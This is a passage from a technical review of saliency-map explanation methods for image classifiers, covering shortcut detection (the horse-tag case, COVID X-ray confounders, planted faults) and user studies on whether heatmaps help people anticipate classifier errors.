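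The same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture. It labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane", and a person blocking the view of the water received negative relevance. A unipolar map could not have shown that the water and the person had opposite effects.

The horse case involved neither a sensitivity map nor a faulty neural network, though it is often cited in favour of heatmaps in general. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) later confirmed the reliance on the tag with another heatmap method, designed to separate a model's systematic behaviour from random artefacts in its maps. It also found that the rider served as a cue for "horse".

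### Clustering many heatmaps

Looking through thousands of heatmaps takes a long time, and a person may stop noticing things. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps for a class into groups. It shrinks each LRP heatmap to 20 by 20 values and links it to the heatmaps most similar to it. If $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between heatmaps $i$ and $j$, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each heatmap's total link strength, the method examines the eigenvalues of

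$$L = D - W$$

The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups that have no links between them. Suppose there are four heatmaps, with a link of strength 1 between the first two and another between the last two. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups are seldom completely separate. Adding a weak link of 0.1 between the second and third heatmaps changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105, and the jump after the second one still indicates two groups. (The published analysis uses a normalised version of $L$, which works in much the same way.)

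Lapuschkin and colleagues found four groups among the older classifier's horse heatmaps. One marked the horse and rider, one marked hurdles and other riding equipment, and two marked the tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape photographs. Neither the photographs nor the network's heatmaps separated into groups like this, so the groups reflected how the older classifier worked.

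SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position. The tag produced two groups, presumably because it ended up in different places once portrait and landscape heatmaps had the same shape. A cue that appeared in a different place in every photograph might not form a group at all.

SpRAy also exposed a fault in the deep network. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their borders. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the fault. This is better evidence for heatmaps than the horse case, because the model was a neural network and the team had already looked through the heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing the fault.

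A person still has to decide which groups reflect faults, since a network may have several legitimate ways of recognising an aeroplane. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) automates part of this work by scoring how clearly the groups in each class separate, which helps a developer decide which classes to inspect first.

### LRP and sensitivity maps compared

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared sensitivity maps with LRP on networks that learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall so that the ball bounces behind the wall. The researchers trained six networks, saved each one at 200 stages of training and measured how much relevance fell on the ball, the paddle and the tunnel. Relevance on the tunnel rose between roughly the 40th and 80th stages, as the networks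 learned this strategy.

Unipolar gradient maps of the same networks did not respond to the tunnel at any stage. They were also brighter around the ball than on it, according to the researchers because moving the ball to those places would change the output most. That is reasonable for a measure of sensitivity, but a person using these maps to look for the network's strategy would have missed it. The comparison covers only one game, and several of the researchers had helped develop LRP.

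Sensitivity maps did better in a study of face morphs, pictures that blend two people's faces so that both can use the same passport. Seibold, Hilsmann and Eisert (2021), in *Focused LRP*, trained a network to detect morphs, using about 2,000 genuine photographs and as many morphs. They then replaced the pixels that each heatmap ranked highest in a morph with the matching pixels from a genuine photograph. This removes traces of the blending without adding grey squares or noise.

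Replacing the pixels chosen by sensitivity maps affected the network's loss and error rate most. Replacing those chosen by LRP had the smallest effect, and Seibold and colleagues' own variant of LRP came in between. The test somewhat favours sensitivity maps, because it rewards finding the pixels whose alteration changes the output. The researchers had also smoothed their sensitivity maps by computing them after the network's second layer and spreading the values over the pixels. They report that their variant was much better at highlighting visible traces of blending when the network was uncertain or wrong.

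### Shortcuts in chest X-rays and in models trained without labels

Shortcuts matter more in classifiers meant for patients. During the pandemic, several groups reported networks that accurately detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined such networks with explanation techniques and found that the networks relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. According to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, the investigation also used generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator, so it did not depend on heatmaps alone.

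The systems' failure in new hospitals supports the finding, although a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself identify the shortcut, since a new hospital may have different patients and equipment. DeGrave and colleagues blame how developers assembled the training data, which they describe as nearly ideal for learning shortcuts. If, for example, most of the positive X-rays come from one hospital and most of the negatives from another, anything that distinguishes the hospitals also predicts the diagnosis.

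They also warn that success on outside data does not show that a system relies on the disease. This seems right, since the other hospital's images may contain the same shortcut. An explanation method could then reveal a fault that the accuracy figures do not.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that shortcuts are also widespread in models trained without labels. Developers build classifiers and other systems on these models, so a single shortcut could affect many systems at once. The paper's evidence comes from explanation techniques that build on LRP, not from sensitivity maps.

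### Planted faults

Discoveries like these show that heatmaps can reveal a shortcut, but they don't show how often heatmaps miss one. To measure that, researchers have to plant faults themselves. In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues planted faults in the training data (misleading backgrounds and wrong labels), in the network (randomised weights) and in the images given to it later (unfamiliar objects).

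Most of the 15 kinds of heatmap reflected the misleading backgrounds, but wrong labels had little effect on them, and maps of unfamiliar objects could look normal. Only guided backpropagation, deconvolution and a few related methods, including some versions of LRP, failed to reveal randomised weights in the upper layers, and they fail in the same way in randomisation tests.

Even for backgrounds, the result depended on how the maps were scored. SmoothGrad with squared values and VarGrad, which did very well when Hooker and colleagues removed pixels and retrained, had similarities of only 0.063 and 0.075 to an ideal map of the background. Against the second, more lenient reference map, they had the highest scores, 0.89 and 0.98. The ideal map is equally bright across the whole background, so comparing against it may be unfair to a method that concentrates on a few parts.

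The study also had 54 people act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the network's predictions and one of three kinds of map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. The table gives the median ratings.

| Network | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
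| Misleading backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the network trained on wrong labels, mostly because its predictions were wrong. The same was true of the network with randomised weights and the one tested on unfamiliar breeds. For the network that relied on backgrounds, most participants said the map did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the network anyway.

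Adebayo and colleagues conclude that detecting a shortcut in a map may not lead to reliable decisions. The ratings are a little more encouraging, since the median for gradient maps fell from 4 to 2. However, every participant saw a map, so the study can't show how people would have rated the network without one. The researchers also point out that most people can spot a wrong dog breed and might rely more on the maps in a field they know nothing about.

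Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. Here every bird had sky behind it and every dog had bamboo, while the horse tag appeared in only a fifth of the horse photographs. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) cautions that results from such tests might not apply to real situations.

### Cues that nobody suspects

In the 2020 experiment, the researchers knew that the background was the problem. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the case where the examiner doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of hands, assess X-rays of knees and recognise dog breeds. The faulty networks were trained on images in which one class always had a planted cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background).

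To check whether a network had learned the cue, they added the cue to images that the network had not assigned to the associated class. If 90 out of 100 such images moved to that class, the network's "spurious score" was 0.9. They counted networks that scored above 0.85 as faulty and those that scored below 0.1 for every cue as clean.

Next they used structural similarity to compare heatmaps from the two kinds of network. As a rule of thumb, they counted scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The results below are for plain gradient maps and the tag.

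| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on an image with the tag, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Clean network on an image with the tag, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Faulty and clean networks on an image with the tag | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Faulty and clean networks on an image without the tag | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The second row weakens the evidence in the first that gradient maps can confirm a known cue. A clean network, which did not rely on the tag, produced a map that resembled the ideal map of the tag almost as closely as the map from a network that did, and more closely for dogs. An examiner who saw the tag highlighted could therefore wrongly conclude that a network relied on it.

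The last row represents an examiner who has only ordinary images. The paper argues that if the faulty network's maps look like a clean network's, nothing will alert the examiner, and concludes that the methods do not reveal an unsuspected cue. But similarity values of 0.32 to 0.42 are weak or barely above weak, so the maps did differ, though not in a way the examiner would recognise as a warning. Two networks trained on the same data can also have quite different maps, as Woerl and colleagues found, and an examiner with a single network has no clean one to compare it with.

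Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that these measures are very hard to interpret. They made ideal heatmaps that marked a planted stripe whenever the faulty network would use it, and compared them with heatmaps of pure noise. On images without the cue, the measure in the last row was 0.991 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.996 for the noise, so it barely distinguished the two.

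A more basic reason for the failure is that a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. This also explains much of the apparent conflict with the horse case. Nobody suspected the horse tag either, but Lapuschkin and colleagues were looking at photographs that contained it. A developer who has the training images can also look at examples that contain the cue, but a hospital that buys a finished network and tests it on its own X-rays may never see it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise users to make maps of images that contain the suspected cue, for the class associated with it.

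Their second user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Only some were told about possible shortcuts. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, concept scores from the method of Kim and colleagues, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. The table gives their median ratings, again from 1 to 5.

| Shown to participants | Clean network, not told | Clean network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
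|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who saw concept scores and knew about possible shortcuts rejected the faulty network. Concept scores offer this advantage only if someone has already thought of the cue. Compared with predictions alone, SmoothGrad maps lowered the faulty network's median from 4 to 3, which is at most a sign of doubt. A one-point difference may not mean much, since among people who saw only predictions and knew about shortcuts, the clean network got a 3 and the faulty one a 4.

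### Shortcuts without a location

The blurred background was hard to detect even for an examiner who knew about it. All the heatmap methods and the concept scores did poorly on it. A blur covers a region, but it alters what is already there instead of adding an object. Maps are even less suited to showing colour casts, texture, contrast and sharpness, because these can belong to the entire image.

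Suppose a classifier uses only the average brightness of an image with 100 pixels:

$$S = 10 \cdot \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} x_i$$

The derivative is 0.1 for every pixel, so the gradient map is uniform. If the image shows an object with a brightness of 0.9 on a background of 0.2, covering one object pixel with black lowers the score by 0.09, while covering a background pixel lowers it by only 0.02. The occlusion map therefore highlights the object, even though the classifier does not detect objects. Gradient times input gives the same values.

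A gradient map can similarly mislead readers when a model responds to sharpness. Suppose a row of nine pixels has brightness 0.2 for the first three, 0.8 for the next three and 0.2 for the last three, and the score is the sum of the squared differences between neighbours. The derivatives are 0, 0, −1.2, 1.2, 0, 1.2, −1.2, 0 and 0. In a photograph, such a map would trace the outlines of objects, so a classifier that measured only sharpness could seem to recognise shapes.

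Shortcuts like these occur in medical data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers, called "detectives", that each respond to one kind of cue, such as sharpness. If a detective can separate positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contains that shortcut. This test revealed sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Because it tests the data, it can show that a shortcut is available but not whether a particular network uses it.

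A map centred on the right organ does not show that a model is free of systematic faults. *Human-level COVID-19 diagnosis from low-dose CT scans* presents Grad-CAM heatmaps of three slices as showing that its model is "paying attention to relevant locations of the image". The heatmaps might have looked the same if the positive scans had been slightly sharper than the others and the model had relied on that difference. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* reports that Bassi and Attux found a bias in their dataset even though LRP heatmaps of their X-ray network agreed with the areas radiologists consider important.

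The maps may still contain traces of such shortcuts that people can't see. Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 faulty and 100 clean networks for each of three planted cues, one of which was noise over the whole image. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single integrated-gradients map whether a faulty or clean network had produced it, and tested it on maps from networks not used in its training. For the noise cue, the classifier was right 72% of the time on one set of simple shapes and 99% on another, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second set, it did almost as well on images that had no noise and belonged to unrelated classes.

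This is good evidence that the maps contain information about a shortcut that has no location. The method is not yet practical for finding unknown shortcuts, because training the classifier required dozens of networks with the fault it was meant to detect.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

A defender of heatmaps can accept most of these results and reply that a map only has to suggest a hypothesis, which an experiment can then test. Lapuschkin and colleagues worked this way when they removed the horse tag, pasted it onto the car and changed the padding around the aeroplanes. On this view, a false alarm does little harm, because if a clean network's map highlights a tag, the examiner can remove the tag, find that the output stays the same and reject the hypothesis.

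The reply deals well with false alarms but not with missed faults, because nobody runs an experiment if the map shows nothing suspicious. Confirming a suspicion doesn't require a map either, since once someone suspects a tag, the spurious score measures its effect on hundreds of images using only the network's outputs. The maps are therefore most valuable for suggesting cues that nobody would have thought of, such as the blue padding. These cues are also the hardest to find if they are missing from the available images or have no specific location in them.

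If a network has learned two shortcuts and either is enough for its prediction, removing one may change nothing, just as covering one bright pixel of the earlier toy image had little effect. Adding the cue to images of another class, as with the sports car, can reveal a dependence that removal misses. If the cue has no location, the examiner has to alter the whole image. For instance, the examiner could blur the sharper X-rays until both classes are equally sharp, then check whether the network can still tell the classes apart.

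## Whether maps help people anticipate a model's errors

A map that contains traces of a fault is useful only if the person looking at it draws the right conclusion. Researchers have tested whether people do so by showing them heatmaps and asking them to predict a classifier's output or judge whether that output is correct. Only some of these experiments include gradient or occlusion maps.

### Predicting what a classifier will do

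Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants studied 12 similar training images and the network's results on them. Half the participants also saw LRP heatmaps of these examples, with red for evidence for the class and blue for evidence against it. Nobody saw a heatmap of the photograph they were making a prediction about.

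The group with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for the group without. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one additional correct prediction per 14 photographs.

Participants did much worse when the network was wrong. Across all groups, they predicted correctly 79.4% of the time when the network correctly detected an animal, 46.9% when it detected one that wasn't there and 36.7% when it missed one. Guessing would give 50%. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%.

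The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% and 43.8% for the two kinds of error, apparently for the group with heatmaps alone. If so, the other figures imply that heatmaps made no difference to predictions of correct outputs and improved predictions of errors by about nine points, though these stayed below chance. That would be more encouraging than the overall average, but Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that they did not design the study to compare types of outcome.

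The heatmaps changed what people noticed. When participants listed features that the network was sensitive to, 83.9% of the heatmap group's answers were on or near the animal, such as legs or a saddle, compared with 54.6% of the other group's. People with heatmaps mentioned background and colour less often. This focus helps if the network relies on legs, but it may distract people from properties such as contrast.

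The choice of heatmap may also have limited the benefit. The researchers chose LRP partly because most people in their pilot studies preferred it to LIME. They used α = 2 and β = 1, one of the settings that Sixt and colleagues had criticised for ignoring later layers.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) compared six methods, including gradient and occlusion maps. They recruited 1,150 people online and, after screening, kept about 240 for each of three tasks, or 30 per group. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs and heatmaps, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without heatmaps. One control group saw no heatmaps, and another saw heatmaps unrelated to the classifier that marked visually conspicuous areas.

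In the first task, a biased classifier told huskies from wolves by whether the background was snow or grass. The second used leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape, so the classifier had to rely on details such as veins and edges. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which an ImageNet network often confuses. In the first and third tasks, the classifier was wrong on half the images, so participants could not do well just by naming the animal. The table gives the average accuracy over the three tests.

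| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient map | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion map | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

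Grad-CAM, occlusion maps and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no heatmap for the huskies and wolves. Gradient maps, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were significantly better than no heatmap for the leaves. No method helped with the foxes.

### Why the three tasks gave different results

Colin and colleagues attribute the difference between the first two tasks to the size of the features. A gradient map shows a large area such as snow as scattered specks, so a viewer may not realise that the whole background matters. Grad-CAM and occlusion maps mark broad areas, which suits a background but is too coarse for the vein of a leaf. This explanation is consistent with the noise in gradient maps, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results.

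For the foxes, they suggest that the heatmaps showed where the network responded but not what it responded to. A user can easily form a rule from a heatmap centred on snow, because snow and grass look different, but not from a bright patch on a fox's ear. This is some evidence for the objection that one number per pixel leaves out information that matters to users.

To test the idea, Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. Similarity was 0.38 to 0.41 for the foxes and 0.24 to 0.31 for the huskies and wolves, depending on the method. They propose that heatmaps stop being useful above a certain similarity. But integrated gradients maps still helped with the leaves, where the highlighted regions had a similarity of 0.411, as high as any for the foxes.

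The tasks also differ in how much people have to learn. People who learn one rule, that snow means "wolf", can predict many of the biased classifier's outputs. The fox errors may have had many causes, and 15 examples may be too few to learn them. Separating these explanations would take more than three tasks.

The methods that scored best in deletion tests were no more useful to people than the others, and if anything slightly less useful, so poor deletion scores do not explain the failure either.

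### Judging whether a label is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave 320 lay people a task closer to everyday use. Participants saw a photograph with a network's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that give the predicted class the highest confidence. Others saw a heatmap of the most noticeable object, made without using the classifier, or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. The researchers dropped plain gradient maps after a pilot study because they were too noisy to be useful.

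| Shown besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Conspicuous object, ignoring the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The network was wrong on two-thirds of these images, half of which contained tiny alterations designed to fool it. On ImageNet, showing people similar images helped them significantly more than showing them Grad-CAM maps. On dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate with either Extremal Perturbation or similar images than with the label and confidence alone.

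Heatmaps look better when the results for unaltered ImageNet photographs are weighted by how often each kind of case occurs. Accepting every label above a fixed confidence level was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence did four points better than this rule, and people who also saw heatmaps did six to eight points better. This last group included people whose heatmap did not depend on the classifier, so some of the benefit may have come from drawing attention to the object, which requires no information about the network.

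On unaltered dog photographs, the fixed rule was right 81.1% of the time. People with heatmaps did worse than that, and people with similar images did slightly better, at 82.9%. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine learning researchers on ImageNet. The six who saw similar images were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. These groups are very small, but the results don't suggest that expertise makes Grad-CAM more helpful.

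*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 participants each. Class names were hidden so that participants had to rely on the explanations. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the network was right. With Grad-CAM heatmaps for bird images, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

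The researchers describe this as confirmation bias. But the task had no group without explanations, so it can't show that the heatmaps caused the trust. Nguyen and colleagues included such a group and found that people with explanations tended to accept the network's labels more often. Only the heatmap that didn't depend on the classifier tended to make people reject more labels.

In *HIVE*'s main task, participants saw four heatmaps of the same image, one for each of four unnamed classes, and chose the class they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM heatmaps of bird images, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. When asked instead which class the network had chosen, they identified it in 53.6% of the cases where the network was wrong. The heatmaps helped people somewhat to identify the network's choice,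 but not to recognize when that choice was a mistake.

Kim and colleagues also tested BagNet, a network that adds up the evidence in a heatmap to get the class score. To identify the network's choice, participants only had to pick the map with the most red and the least blue. On bird images, they identified it 50.4% of the time when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. Even an exact breakdown of the score is therefore not enough if people can't judge the total by eye.

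Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without them only if it was 6.2% more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate in high-risk ones. Their rating of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 after they learned how well they had done. These results are a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on ratings. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, for example, asked 65 graduate students whether gradient maps gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. Their answers measure satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with a map that doesn't help them spot a mistake.

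### How people read a map with one colour

A viewer who sees a bright patch next to the label "husky" may conclude that the patch is the reason for the label, or at least supports it. A unipolar map justifies neither conclusion, as in the earlier case of the word "astronaut" in a medical text.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) argues that users may misinterpret maps that don't match the question they have in mind, as when someone who needs a contrastive map is looking at an ordinary one. Participants in the experiments often accepted wrong labels. This is consistent with people treating heatmaps as support for the label, but it doesn't show what they took the colours to mean.

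None of these experiments tests whether adding signs would help. Alqaraawi and colleagues used only signed heatmaps, so they had no unsigned version to compare them with. Colin and colleagues compared different methods, not the same map with and without signs. Their version of gradient times input used the magnitude of the gradient, so its weak results are not evidence against signed contributions.

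A direct test would show two groups the same maps, with signs for only one group, and ask both whether covering a region would raise or lower the class score. Signs would almost certainly help people answer that question. It is less clear that they would help people recognise errors, since a network can be wrong with little visible evidence against its answer.

### Radiologists' markings and the model's evidence

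In medicine, researchers often evaluate heatmaps by comparing them with an expert's markings. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven methods, including occlusion, LRP, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lungs, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same X-rays to provide a human benchmark.

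The study used two measures, overlap and hit rate. Overlap is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. Hit rate is the share of cases in which a heatmap's highest value, or the point a radiologist chose, falls inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but on average it was 26.6% worse than the human benchmark in overlap and 29.4% worse in hit rate. The gap was largest for lung lesions, though Grad-CAM did better than the human benchmark in overlap for two findings.

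These results measure the heatmaps' agreement with radiologists, not their faithfulness to the model. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that poor agreement could come from either the network or the heatmap method. For example, the network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969 (this measures how well scores separate positive from negative cases, and 1 is perfect). Yet the highest point of the heatmap fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. The network may have used other signs that a patient had a device, or Grad-CAM may have failed to show that the network used the device itself.

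*MedicalPatchNet*, a paper on a chest X-ray classifier with built-in explanations, gives the example of an enlarged heart. Radiologists often outline the whole heart, while a heatmap may mark only the edges the network needs to recognise the enlargement. Both are reasonable, but they overlap poorly. If a network detected fractures from a marker on the X-ray, a heatmap of the bones would look right to a radiologist but misrepresent what the network used.

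### Maps as a warning in hospitals

Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM tended to agree better with radiologists when the network was more confident. A badly placed heatmap might therefore be a sign of an error, but the confidence score might already provide the same information. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether adding heatmaps to confidence scores improves error prediction. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested both on X-rays from that hospital, another American hospital and two hospitals in Vietnam.

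They measured how strongly a heatmap concentrates on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the heatmap's values inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

If 60% of the values fall in a region that covers 40% of the image, $E$ is 1.5. For Grad-CAM maps of the convolutional network, the probability that a randomly chosen correct positive finding had a higher $E$ than a randomly chosen false one was 0.484 at the training hospital and 0.618 in Vietnam. A useless measure would give 0.5. A simple confidence measure, the distance between the class score and the threshold for reporting a finding, gave 0.646 and 0.685.

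Adding $E$ to an error detector that already used confidence did not meaningfully improve it for either model at any site, and made it worse for the convolutional network in Vietnam. At the training hospital, findings with more concentrated heatmaps had been slightly more likely to be wrong once confidence was taken into account. In Vietnam they were more likely to be right, the reverse of the relationship the detector had learned.

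The test involved no human readers, and $E$ is a crude measure. A network can falsely report a lung disease because of something in the lung, and its heatmap will then fall on the chest. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's positive findings had an $E$ below 1. A radiologist might notice a more specific problem, such as a bright patch on a rib, but the result is evidence against using this kind of automatic check as a safeguard.

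Doctors seem to gain little from the maps. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps, a fifth of a scan per surgeon, was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from the prediction, which left less room for the maps to help.

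Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which showing clinicians explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model. If this holds generally, a hospital cannot rely on its clinicians to catch a biased model by looking at its explanations.

### Training and the choice of task

Defenders of heatmaps can reply that these experiments gave people too little practice. Participants in Colin and colleagues' study finished in five to eight minutes, and those in Nguyen and colleagues' study had five practice questions. Nguyen and colleagues concede that each kind of explanation may need its own training procedure.

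Some evidence suggests that practice helps. In the task with huskies and wolves, accuracy with gradient maps rose from 53.9% in the first test to 73.3% in the third, while accuracy without heatmaps rose only from 55.7% to 62.9%. With the foxes, accuracy with gradient maps showed no such improvement. Practice may teach people to recognise a snowy background in a speckled map, but it can't make up for information missing from the map.

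*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that *HIVE* gets unreliable ratings because it asks people to rate vague concepts on fine-grained scales. This criticism applies mainly to *HIVE*'s tests of networks that compare images with stored examples. It applies less to the task of choosing among four heatmaps, which has a right answer.

A more important mismatch is that a sensitivity map describes how one image's score responds to changes in that image, while most of these tasks test people on new images or on whether a label is true. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) used a task closer to what the maps measure. Participants saw a heatmap of an image and then predicted the classifier's score when only certain patches of the same image remained visible. Even in such a test, a correct occlusion map could mislead people when either of two regions is enough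 to keep the score high, because covering only one of them barely changes the score.

Better tasks would measure more fairly what people can learn from maps, but they would not justify the common practice of showing a doctor or customer one heatmap beside one prediction. Doctors and customers usually need to know whether the prediction is right, and the existing tasks are realistic enough for them.
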